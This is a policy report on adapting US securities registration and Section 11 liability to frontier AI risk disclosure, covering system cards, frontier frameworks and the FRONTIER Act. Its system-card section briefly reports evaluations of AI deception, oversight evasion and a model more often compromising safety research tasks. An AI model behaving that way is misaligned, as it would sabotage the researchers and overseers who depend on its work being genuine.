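# Securities-style mandatory disclosure, with liability for material misstatements, for frontier AI risk

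## How US registration statements work, and what AI developers publish about risk

Securities-style disclosure for frontier AI is a proposal that would require a company that trains one of the most capable AI models to file a public document about the model's risks. The company would be liable for any material misstatement in the document, even an innocent one. The proposal is modeled on US securities law. Since 1933, a company that wants to sell securities (shares, bonds and similar investments) to the American public has had to first file a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks. If something important in that statement is false, people who bought the securities can sue the company for their losses without showing that anyone lied.

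AI developers already publish a good deal about risk in system cards, which are long reports on their models, and in frontier AI frameworks, which are policies on how they will handle catastrophic dangers. Both began as voluntary, so each company chose what to test, what to report and how to word it.

Securities-style disclosure is attractive because the government doesn't have to decide which AI models are safe. It has to make developers state what they know and hold them liable for false statements. But many statements about AI risk are hard to check. An auditor can compare last year's revenue with bank records, but no comparable record shows whether a model could help a novice build a biological weapon. When nobody can check a statement, a court will struggle to decide whether it was false or how much it mattered.

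### The Securities Act of 1933

Some US states regulated the sale of securities before 1929, but the federal government largely did not. Fraud, dangerous investments and easy credit were common in the 1920s, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Securities and Exchange Commission*, and the stock market crash of 1929 cost investors and banks large sums. Congress responded with two statutes. The Securities Act of 1933 governs the sale of new securities. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers later trading and regular company reports, and it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which administers both statutes.

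Section 5, the core of the *Securities Act of 1933*, forbids anyone to use the mails or interstate commerce to sell a security unless a registration statement for it is in effect or an exemption applies. A seller who violates Section 5 must give buyers their money back with interest.

A company that registers may sell shares to any willing buyer, even if it has no profits and poor prospects, provided that it describes its condition truthfully. According to the SEC's *Statutes and Regulations*, the information is there so that investors, not the government, can judge whether to buy. Some states at the time instead let officials block offerings they thought unfair.

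A company is exempt from registration if it sells securities only to a limited number of people or institutions, raises only a small amount, or sells only within one state. Anthropic and OpenAI financed their early growth almost entirely with venture capital and private placements, as Jia notes in *The LLM Public Offering*, so they grew very large without having to file a registration statement. The duty to disclose starts when a company sells securities to the public, so a developer's models can become much more dangerous without triggering it.

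### What the filing must contain

Companies usually register a first public sale of securities on Form S-1, which requires descriptions of the company's business, its property and the security, along with information about management and financial statements certified by independent accountants. An SEC rulebook called Regulation S-K contains most of the detailed requirements for everything except the financial statements. The company must also add any material information needed to keep its statements from being misleading. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court set that standard in *TSC Industries v. Northway*, and Jia points out in *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?* that it does not depend on the technology a company sells.

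Item 105 of Regulation S-K requires a company to discuss in its filing, under the heading "Risk Factors", the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky, and to explain concisely how each one affects the company or the securities. The rule, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Risk factors*, discourages including risks that could apply to any company. It also requires plain English and, if the discussion is longer than fifteen pages, a summary of no more than two pages.

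In 2005, the SEC extended risk factors from prospectuses to annual and quarterly reports. Paul Atkins, then a commissioner and now the SEC's chairman, recalled in a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, that he had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". Instead, risk factors are now on average among the longest sections of an annual report. The SEC introduced the summary requirement in 2020 in the hope of shortening them, but many companies kept the long version and put a summary on top.

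Atkins suspects that lawyers write risk factors partly as a defence, because a company that warned of an event is harder to sue if it happens. AI developers who were liable for omissions would also have a reason to list every risk, and readers may learn less from sixty pages of warnings than from three.

### Review and the effective date

Staff in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance examine some registration statements to see whether they meet the disclosure requirements. They do not judge whether the securities are a good investment, and the SEC does not guarantee that a filing is accurate. However, the SEC brings enforcement actions every year against companies that left out important information.

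A company can sell securities under a registration statement only after the statement takes effect. By statute that happens twenty days after filing, but in practice companies delay the automatic date, answer the SEC staff's comments, and then ask the agency to declare the filing effective on a day that suits the sale. Control over that date gives the SEC more power than its formal role suggests. In 2012 the Carlyle Group, an investment firm, wanted to go public with a clause requiring shareholders to settle disputes in arbitration instead of court. By Atkins's account, SEC staff told Carlyle that its filing would not take effect while the clause remained, though the Commission had never written down such a policy. Carlyle removed the clause, and the Commission ended the practice in September 2025 by a vote of three to one.

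If a developer could not release a model until its risk filing took effect, the agency receiving the filing could delay the release, much as the SEC can delay a securities offering. A disclosure law could gradually become a licensing law in this way, even though legislators had not voted for licensing.

The SEC is also moving to loosen the system. On May 19, 2026, it proposed what it calls the most significant modernization of registered offerings in more than 20 years, according to Maynard Nexsen's *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting* (2026). The changes would let many more companies use Form S-3, a shorter form for companies that already report regularly. The SEC estimates that a companion proposal would put 81% of current public companies in a class with lighter disclosure duties, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026).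 The SEC can rewrite its own forms and rules, but only Congress can change the liability provision, Section 11, because it is a statute.

### Section 11, element by element

Section 11, titled *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* in the U.S. Code, covers untrue statements of material fact, omissions of material facts that the rules required, and omissions of material facts needed to keep the other statements from being misleading. Suppose a company's product passed nine safety tests and failed a tenth. Writing that it passed all ten would be an untrue statement, and writing only that it passed nine may be a misleading omission. Leaving out a major lawsuit that Regulation S-K required the company to describe would be an omission of a required fact.

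Omitting a fact creates liability under Section 11 only if a rule requires the filing to include that fact or if leaving it out makes another statement misleading. Liability for omissions therefore depends heavily on what the rules require a filing to contain. Section 11 also applies to whether a statement was true when that part of the filing took effect, so later events do not make an accurate filing false.

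**Who can sue.** Anyone who acquired the security can sue, including someone who bought it from another investor on an exchange, unless the defendant proves that the buyer already knew the truth. Buyers normally don't have to show that they relied on the registration statement. Those who buy after the company has published an earnings statement covering at least twelve months from the effective date must show reliance, but they can do so without proving that they read the registration statement.

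However, the buyer must have bought a share that the false filing covered. The workplace messaging company Slack went public in 2019 through a direct listing, in which existing shareholders sell straight to the public. It offered 118 million registered shares, and holders of another 165 million unregistered shares could sell at the same time. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 30,000 shares on the first day and 220,000 later, and sued when the price fell. About 42% of the shares available for sale were registered, and buyers on an exchange ordinarily cannot tell which kind they received.

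In *Slack Technologies, LLC v. Pirani* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that plaintiffs suing under Section 11 must trace their shares to the registration statement they allege is misleading. Section 11 gives a claim to a person who acquired "such security", which the Court read to mean a security registered under that statement. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether Pirani could meet that test. Jones Day's *Even in a Direct Listing, Section 11 Requires Plaintiffs to Trace Shares* (2023) explains that buyers who cannot trace their shares must rely on the 1934 Act, where claims are harder to prove. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Limits Who May Sue Under Section 11* predicts the same tracing difficulty wherever registered and unregistered shares have mixed, not only in direct listings.

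Section 11 lets investors sue only if they can trace their securities to the misleading registration statement. An AI model can harm people who never bought anything from its developer, so an adapted law would need a different rule for who may sue.

**Who can be sued.** Everyone who signed the registration statement can be sued, including the issuer (the company selling the securities) and its chief officers, all of whom must sign. So can every director, anyone who agreed to be named as a future director, every underwriter (a bank that buys the securities from the company and resells them), and certain experts. An expert is liable only for the part he or she prepared or certified, and only after consenting to be named. These experts are usually accountants, but the 1933 text also covers engineers and anyone "whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him", which might include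 an outside tester of AI models if courts came to regard such testing as a profession.

**Strict liability for the issuer.** Defences open to other defendants begin with the words "no person, other than the issuer", so the company itself is liable for a material misstatement however careful it was. It can still argue that the statement was true, that any error was immaterial, that the buyer knew of it, or that something else caused the loss. A rough rationale is that the issuer has the facts and keeps the proceeds of the sale, while a director or a bank has to find the facts out.

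**The due diligence defence.** Everyone else can escape by proving diligence, and how much they must prove depends on who wrote the passage:

- For ordinary passages, a director or underwriter must show a reasonable investigation, after which he or she had reasonable ground to believe the passage true, and did believe it.
- For a passage that rests on an expert's authority, such as the audited accounts, the other defendants need not investigate. They must show that they did not believe it false and had no reasonable ground to.
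- The expert must have investigated his or her own passage, or must show that the company misquoted it.

The standard of care is that of "a prudent man in the management of his own property". A director can also avoid liability by resigning before the registration statement takes effect and telling both the SEC and the company in writing that he or she will not be responsible for it.

If a buyer pays the company's offering price of $100 for a share and sells it for $60 before suing, the claim for damages starts at $40. If the defendants prove that $15 of the fall came from a market-wide slump, the claim drops to $25. The defendants bear the burden of proof, so if nobody can show what caused the fall, the buyer can still claim the full $40.

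Someone who paid $130 on the exchange and also sold at $60 has lost $70 but can claim no more than $40, because the formula counts the purchase price only up to the $100 offering price. If a buyer still holds the share when the suit is filed, the formula uses its value on that day, so a share worth $70 gives a claim of $30. If that buyer then sells for $85 before judgment, the claim falls to $15. If the buyer instead sells for $50, the claim stays at $30, because a sale after the suit is filed cannot increase it.

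The defendants are generally liable jointly, so a buyer can collect the whole sum from any one of them, though outside directors have a more lenient rule and an underwriter ordinarily pays no more than the total price of the securities it handled. Buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered the falsehood, or should have, and no later than three years after the public offering. That is usually long enough to discover errors in financial accounts, but a wrong statement about what an AI model might one day do could easily go undiscovered for longer.

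### Two neighbouring claims

Investors have two other main ways to sue. Section 12(a)(2) of the 1933 Act covers oral sales pitches and the prospectus, which is the main part of the registration statement and goes to buyers. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC made under the 1934 Act, is the general rule against securities fraud. It requires scienter, which means intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. Berman Tabacco, a law firm that represents investors, says in *High Court Cuts Defendants Slack on Direct Listings* that Section 11 is so powerful because it lacks this requirement.

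| | Section 11 | Section 12(a)(2) | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the falsehood | Registration statement | Prospectus or oral communication | Any statement connected with a purchase or sale of securities |
| Plaintiff | Buyer who can trace the security to the filing | Person who bought from the defendant | Buyer or seller |
| Defendant | Issuer, signers, directors, underwriters, named experts | Seller | Maker of the statement |
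| Fault | None needed for the issuer; others must prove due diligence | Seller must prove that reasonable care would not have revealed the falsehood | Plaintiff must prove scienter |
| Reliance | Usually unnecessary | Unnecessary | Necessary, though courts often presume it |
| Cause of the loss | Defendant must prove other causes | Defendant must prove other causes | Plaintiff must prove that the falsehood caused it |
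| Remedy | Fall in price, by the formula | Money back with interest, or damages if the buyer has sold | Loss that the fraud caused |

In *Slack*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether the tracing rule also applies to claims under Section 12(a)(2). Mann (2023), in *Justices limit suits challenging misleading securities registration statements*, noted a footnote in which the Court cautioned that Sections 11 and 12(a)(2) use different language.

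An AI developer that sincerely believed a wrong risk assessment would owe nothing under a rule like Rule 10b-5, but would have to pay under one like Section 11. A court case under the second kind of rule would focus on whether the assessment was wrong rather than on what the developer's staff believed.

### System cards

The closest thing AI developers have to a prospectus is the card they write and publish with a model, which grew out of academic practice. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the model card, which states a model's intended use, its known limitations and how well it performs for different groups of people. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) recounts how system cards extended the idea to the risks of deploying a model.

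Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released that September, is more than 200 pages long. It covers chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, hacking, responses to harmful requests, resistance to hijacking by hidden instructions, signs that the model deceives people or evades oversight, and the model's possible welfare. About 40 of those pages report ordinary capability scores. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which assess all its models together, and uses each system card to explain what a new model changes.

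Such a document combines test results, expert opinions and the developer's own judgements. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the level of 0.80 that Anthropic had set as notable. Someone with the test records could check those figures. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. Anthropic said it was difficult to settle "with full confidence" whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known weapon, and it applied the matching safeguards as a precaution. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", without giving a number for either term in the card's summary.

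OpenAI follows a similar practice. Before releasing its model Astra, it promised in *Path to Astra* to publish details of safety testing in a system card at launch. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. Outsiders cannot simply repeat the count, because the tasks are OpenAI's own.

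In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's card for those two earlier models with four of its older cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, which depended on internal test software, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or settings closed to the public. Reporting such results was common across the industry, and Anthropic told readers more than its rivals did about how its models compared with others.

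Their sharper complaint was about emphasis. The card included a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but the researchers thought Anthropic had placed it inconspicuously beneath a reassuring headline. Securities lawyers would recognise the question of whether presenting true facts in an unhelpful order can make a document misleading.

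Developers can also revise a card at any time. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. The next day, it removed a quotation that it had attributed to the wrong model and corrected its account of an outside group's findings. Prompt correction is good practice, but liability under Section 11 depends on the registration statement as it stood on its effective date, so a correction the following day would not undo it.

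### Frontier AI frameworks

While a system card describes a particular model, a frontier AI framework is mostly a set of promises about what the company will do as its models improve. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted a framework that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

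A typical framework sets capability thresholds. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a person with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, and commits to testing for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) against theft and add safeguards before release. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve include a procedure for changing the policy.

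AI developers differ in how firmly they word their commitments. OpenAI wrote that it does not deploy models above its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". A company can hardly break a promise worded like xAI's, so a law that punished only false statements would give every developer a reason to use such wording.

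### Who checked these documents

For most of their history, AI developers were not required to publish information about risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), which advised the state's governor, found that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency and recommended "trust but verify". California now requires large developers to publish a risk framework and follow it. Outside experts took part in testing, usually at the developer's invitation, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September 2026 card in-house.

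In a financial audit, the accountant sees the company's books. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an equivalent for AI, in which outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety claims. Few companies had promised anything close to this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' commitments and found almost no role for internal auditors. On external review, G42, a company from Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for promising annual audits of its compliance. OpenAI scored 50% for promising outside checks on its security and safeguards but not on whether it followed its framework. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI scored 10% each.

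Anthropic scored 75% for promising roughly annual outside reviews, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the company had run its bioweapons tests on schedule, but would have no reason to assess the quality of those tests.

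## What an AI version of the regime would require

Congress could turn the system card into an AI risk filing by making it compulsory and attaching liability to false statements in it. Most parts of the 1933 Act have a workable counterpart for AI, but the remedy is much harder to adapt. Section 11 lets buyers of a security recover losses from a fall in its price, and most of the people a model could hurt haven't bought anything.

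The most legally detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with five cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the outside audits the bill would require. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress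 ends in January 2027 must be reintroduced.

### What sets off the duty to file

Securities law requires disclosure when a company sells shares to the public, which is easy to observe. The nearest equivalent for AI is the release of a model, but a model can be dangerous before release because the developer's staff may already be using it or someone may steal it. A law could start the duty to disclose when training begins, though the developer would have little to report because it wouldn't yet know what the model can do.

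Under the FRONTIER Act, any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. A "large" developer, defined as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

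A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current "disclosure statement" on file. This rule resembles Section 5 of the 1933 Act, which forbids sales without a registration statement, but the disclosure statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contact people. It contains nothing about risk, so a developer could satisfy the rule even if its transparency report were entirely false.

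Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, would keep the existing trigger and add AI to the reports that public companies already file. Their model is the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule. Under that rule, a public company must report a material cyberattack on Form 8-K, the form for urgent news, within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. It must also describe in its annual report how it manages cyber risk. They propose the same two duties for AI, along with SEC guidance on which AI incidents count as material.

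OpenAI and Anthropic were private, and so outside these rules, when the proposal was written. It would bring such companies under them by reversing parts of the JOBS Act, a 2012 law that made it easier for large companies to stay private. Before 2012, a company generally had to start reporting once it had 500 shareholders of record. The threshold is now 2,000, or 500 who are not "accredited" (roughly, wealthy or financially expert). Employees paid in stock don't count, and an investment vehicle that pools many people's money counts as one shareholder.

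Anthropic has since filed to go public, so it may become subject to securities disclosure rules without any change in the law. But the number of shareholders a developer has is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A developer with a dozen wealthy owners could train the world's most capable model without having to report publicly under either the old threshold or the new one.

### Who the filing is for

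Strauss and colleagues also keep investors as the audience for disclosure, which limits what a company would have to report. They want companies to report consequences for "operations, customers, or financial results" rather than abstract capabilities. Their examples of material incidents include major service outages and errors that force a company to compensate many customers. Under this approach, a developer that discovered its model could help someone make a pathogen would have to report the discovery only if it was likely to affect the business.

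In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes Anthropic's prospectus for treating harm to other people only as a possible cost to Anthropic. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the costs that fall on third parties. It would disclose, for example, who checks an AI system's work and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti bases the proposal on Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to balancing shareholders' interests with the public's. A separate document filed on that basis would not be part of the registration statement, so Section 11 would not apply to it.

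Other proposals would have developers report mainly to the government. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to government, other companies and civil society. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already required developers to tell the government when they were training a model above a set size and to share the results of certain safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

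In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) revives a plan she published in 2023 with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. A developer would have to register its most advanced models with a national registry before deploying them. Each filing would describe the model's size, its training data, the tests the developer had run and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The filing would stay confidential, like a tax return, and the developer would not have to meet any safety standard to register.

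A confidential filing can include details that would help a rival or a terrorist if published, but customers, journalists and outside researchers can't compare it with what they know. The FRONTIER Act tries to serve both the government and the public. It lets developers redact the public report to protect trade secrets or public safety, but requires them to send the full version to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department.

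### What it must contain, and who signs it

Liability for omissions depends largely on which items the rules require, so a gap in the list can protect a developer that stays silent. The FRONTIER Act requires a transparency report to cover every assessment of catastrophic risk conducted "pursuant to" the developer's own frontier AI framework, including the results. A developer could run an exploratory test outside its framework, get an alarming result and argue that the report didn't have to mention it. The government could reply that the omission conveyed a false impression, which the bill also forbids, but a broader list of required items would avoid that dispute.

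Hadfield's wording is useful because it refers to what the developer knows. It may be impossible to prove whether a model could help a novice build a weapon, but investigators can compare a company's statement about what it knew with its test logs and internal messages. The weakness of this wording is that a company that runs fewer tests has less to disclose.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026, covers the automation of AI research, meaning how much a company uses its existing models to build new ones. The plan concentrates on figures an examiner could audit. Developers would report the share of their computing power that goes to autonomous research and the share of AI-produced work that a person examined. Their own estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI had replaced, would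 only supplement those figures.

Section 11 gives officers and directors a personal reason to ask hard questions before a filing goes out. The AI proposals are weaker on this. The FRONTIER Act requires a signature from the lead auditor who checks a large developer's compliance with its framework, but the contents it lists for the transparency report don't include a signature from anyone at the developer. ARI would make each company name an officer responsible for its framework. An AI law closer to Section 11 would require the chief executive, the head of safety and the directors to sign the filing, and would give everyone except the company a due diligence defence.

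### Keeping it up to date

An AI risk filing would need frequent updates because people keep discovering what a model can do after its release, sometimes simply by connecting it to better tools.

ARI uses the SEC's timetable. Developers would file every quarter, as public companies do on Form 10-Q, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how much of their research is automated. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and publish a new transparency report when it substantially changes how a model is deployed, for instance by releasing its weights.

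Suppose, though, that a developer learns six months after release that a model is much better at hacking than its report said. If there has been no incident and the model hasn't been modified, the transparency rules don't clearly require a correction. The bill requires a licensed outside assessor only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The assessor must tell the government within seven days if new information shows that the company's risk controls are no longer adequate.

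### Why the Section 11 remedy does not carry over

Suppose a developer reports that its model does not meaningfully help people make a nerve agent, although its own tests showed that it does. A year later, someone uses the model to make one and seriously injures sixty people at a concert. The Section 11 damages formula starts with the price the plaintiff paid. The people at the concert paid the developer nothing, so their damages would be zero. A customer who bought a $240 subscription might get the money back, even though the false statement did not harm that customer.

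The victims would also struggle to prove that the false statement caused their injuries. Section 11 buyers seldom have to prove that they read the filing, because the share price is assumed to reflect its contents. The people at the concert would have to argue that a truthful report would have led somebody, perhaps a regulator or a worried board member, to do something that prevented the attack. An adapted law could reverse the burden of proof, as Section 11 does, and make the developer prove that the attack would have happened anyway. That would help the victims, but a developer might still win by showing that a rival's model offered the same assistance.

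If the attack never happens, the developer has hidden the same danger, but there is no victim to sue. Shareholders can suffer a loss even if the product never injures anyone, because investors price the risk and the shares can fall as soon as the truth comes out. There is no similar market price for the risk to the public.

A legislature could try to calculate the missing price. If the filing put the yearly chance of a disaster at *q*, the honest figure was *p*, and the disaster would cost *L*, the damages for each year would be:

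(*p* − *q*) × *L*

If the honest figure is one in 10,000, the reported figure is one in a million and the disaster would cost $10 billion, this comes to $990,000. If the honest figure is instead one in 1,000, it comes to nearly $10 million. The answer depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. A court could not get a value for *p* or *q* from ratings such as Anthropic's "very low" and "low".

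### Fines, injunctions and bans

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on fines, which only the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general can seek. The rule on false statements changes from one filing to another:

| Filing | Who files | Main reader | What the bill punishes | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Any frontier developer | Public | Knowingly inaccurate statements and false impressions, unless made in good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation per day |
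| Disclosure statement | Large developers | Commerce Department | False information, with no mention of knowledge | $10,000 per day |
| Response to an outside assessment | Very large developers | Commerce Department | Material misrepresentations and omissions, with no mention of knowledge | $1 million per violation per day |

The bill's closest rule to Section 11 therefore applies to a document that goes to the government. Its rule for the public report is closer to Rule 10b-5, because the government has to show that the developer knew a statement was inaccurate. The good-faith exception would matter if a court decided that "knowingly" applied to inaccurate statements but not to false impressions. A developer that misled readers by accident would then be liable unless it had acted reasonably, which is quite close to the due diligence defence. Otherwise the exception seems redundant, since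 nobody knowingly makes an inaccurate statement in good faith.

ARI also limits penalties to knowingly false statements and protects companies that correct their own errors in good faith. This caution is reasonable because honest experts disagree about what a model can do. But a knowledge standard makes it hard to punish a developer for wrongly answering a question it never looked into.

A developer that left a false report uncorrected for a year could be fined up to $365 million if a court treated it as one continuing violation. The attorneys general could also seek an injunction to make the developer comply. The fine could deter a dishonest company, but neither remedy would compensate the people at the concert.

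Blocking the model may be a stronger threat. The 1933 Act lets the SEC issue a stop order, which suspends a registration statement that contains a material misstatement. Hadfield proposes something similar for AI. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, possibly every time their software called it, and would face penalties if they didn't. Suspending the registration would then shut off commercial use without the government having to police every user.

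The FRONTIER Act also lets the Secretary of Commerce halt the development or use of a model, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying. The test is whether the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which has little to do with the developer's honesty. The Secretary could halt a very dangerous model even if its developer had described the risk truthfully, but could not issue such an order against a developer for lying about a moderately risky model.

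Congress could also offer developers a legal protection, such as a cap on damages, and withdraw it from any company whose filing was false. ARI rejects such protections, saying compliance should create no safe harbour. Its position makes sense for victims, because a cap would reduce what they could recover from an honest developer whose model hurt them.

### Liability for the harm itself

A simpler way to compensate the victims is to make developers pay for the damage their models do, whatever they said beforehand. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in July 2026, would do this by declaring frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity. The law already treats the use of explosives this way, so people who use them must pay for the damage they cause even without proof that they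 were careless.

The model bill covers harms that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure or sicken at least 500, cause more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury. All frontier developers that helped build the model would be jointly liable, and none could use the defense that the AI had acted on its own. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years afterwards.

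The case for liability for harm rests partly on consent. An investor who reads an honest warning and buys anyway has accepted the risk, so it is fair that an honest issuer owes nothing when the shares collapse. The people at the concert had not agreed to any risk, and a truthful system card would not have changed that. Under liability for harm, a court also would not have to decide whether a prediction about risk was false. It would only have to decide whether the model caused the injury, which may be difficult but is a familiar question for courts.

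However, this liability applies only after a disaster. A developer that hides a serious danger pays nothing if no disaster follows, and the government misses information that might have helped it act. A large enough catastrophe could also cost more than the developer owns, and the model bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance. Sixty injured people are also too few to meet the bill's thresholds, so the concert victims would have to rely on ordinary claims such as negligence.

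The choice between the two kinds of liability also affects how candid companies are. In a negligence case, a published warning can help prove that the company foresaw the danger. As Chakravorti points out, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Under strict liability for harm, fault is irrelevant, so an honest warning adds less to the company's legal risk. The model bill would only partly reduce the risk of speaking candidly, because it preserves negligence claims alongside its own. It also preserves fraud claims, and a legislature could adopt both kinds of liability.

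### Whether the government could check the filings

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) argues that disclosure and registration rules tend to demand more than agencies can verify. Disclosure takes more work from an agency than it appears to. The company collects the information, but the agency has to know what to ask for and then needs auditors or whistleblowers to find out whether the answers are true. Developers may be unable to answer some questions, since they often can't foresee the effects of their own systems.

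Earlier disclosure requirements have had discouraging results. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish lists of the AI they used, but at most half of the agencies known to use AI published one. Customs and Border Protection declined to count its facial scanning as AI. After the Food and Drug Administration stopped checking random samples of food labels, a government watchdog concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

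They also doubt that disclosure would work as well for AI as it has for securities. Shareholders can afford to bring large lawsuits over false statements, analysts translate complicated filings into prices, and an investor who dislikes what a company discloses can sell. A person worried about someone else's AI model has none of these advantages.

The objection is partly about volume, and that part is weaker for frontier AI. The federal lists involved hundreds of agencies that disagreed about what counted as AI, whereas a rule based on computing power and spending, like ARI's, would cover only a handful of companies. Guha and colleagues also warn that registration criteria may not track risk. Hadfield accepts this and says the threshold should mark the point at which government stops understanding the technology, regardless of where the danger begins.

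Hadfield argues that the registry would create the expertise regulators need, because officials who read every developer's filings would learn what to ask next and could compare companies' answers. That is plausible over several years, but until then false filings could easily get past inexperienced staff. ARI would start with government examiners who test the models and inspect each company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. The FRONTIER Act would use outside auditors with access to the developer's records and staff. Examiners or auditors would do more than a registry to catch a company that misreported its test results, but they could not settle what a test means when the experts disagree.

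Guha and colleagues recommend starting with reports of adverse events, like those that drug companies send to the Food and Drug Administration. An incident leaves logs and witnesses, so an agency can investigate one more easily than it can judge a forecast. But the worst disasters that system cards cover have never happened, and a developer would have no incident to report until one did.

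## Economic theory of disclosure under liability

A law on AI risk filings would affect what developers publish and could also affect what they try to find out. Economists have studied both effects since about 1980, mostly with simple models of a seller that knows, or could learn, more about its product than buyers do.

### Why firms might disclose without a mandate

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller deciding how to label a box of apples. Buyers know from the size of the box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them and cannot lie. If the label is blank, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have printed "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", they should assume it holds exactly six, because a seller with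 seven would have printed "at least seven". The seller therefore gains nothing from a vague label and prints the true number.

Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year. In the process economists call unraveling, the firm with the best product discloses first, then the second best has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst is silent. If unraveling worked perfectly, the law would only need to punish lies. Modest publishing costs would not necessarily prevent full disclosure. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), it can survive as long as publishing never leaves a firm worse off than admitting to the worst possible news.

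However, Grossman limited the argument to claims that buyers can check afterwards at no cost, such as a diamond seller's claim about a stone's weight. A doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world has told patients very little, because nobody has defined "best". A developer's claim that its model poses low catastrophic risk is closer to the doctor's claim than to the diamond seller's.

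In Grossman's account, a warranty can substitute for disclosure when buyers cannot check quality. Drivers can't judge how well a car was built, but they can tell when it breaks down, so a company that won't guarantee against breakdowns reveals that its cars are unreliable. Liability for harm works like a compulsory warranty, since the AI developer pays when observable harm occurs.

### Why silence often pays

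Unraveling also requires buyers to know that the seller has the relevant information. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers managers who may have no news. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains, unraveling fails in such models because a party without evidence cannot prove that it has none.

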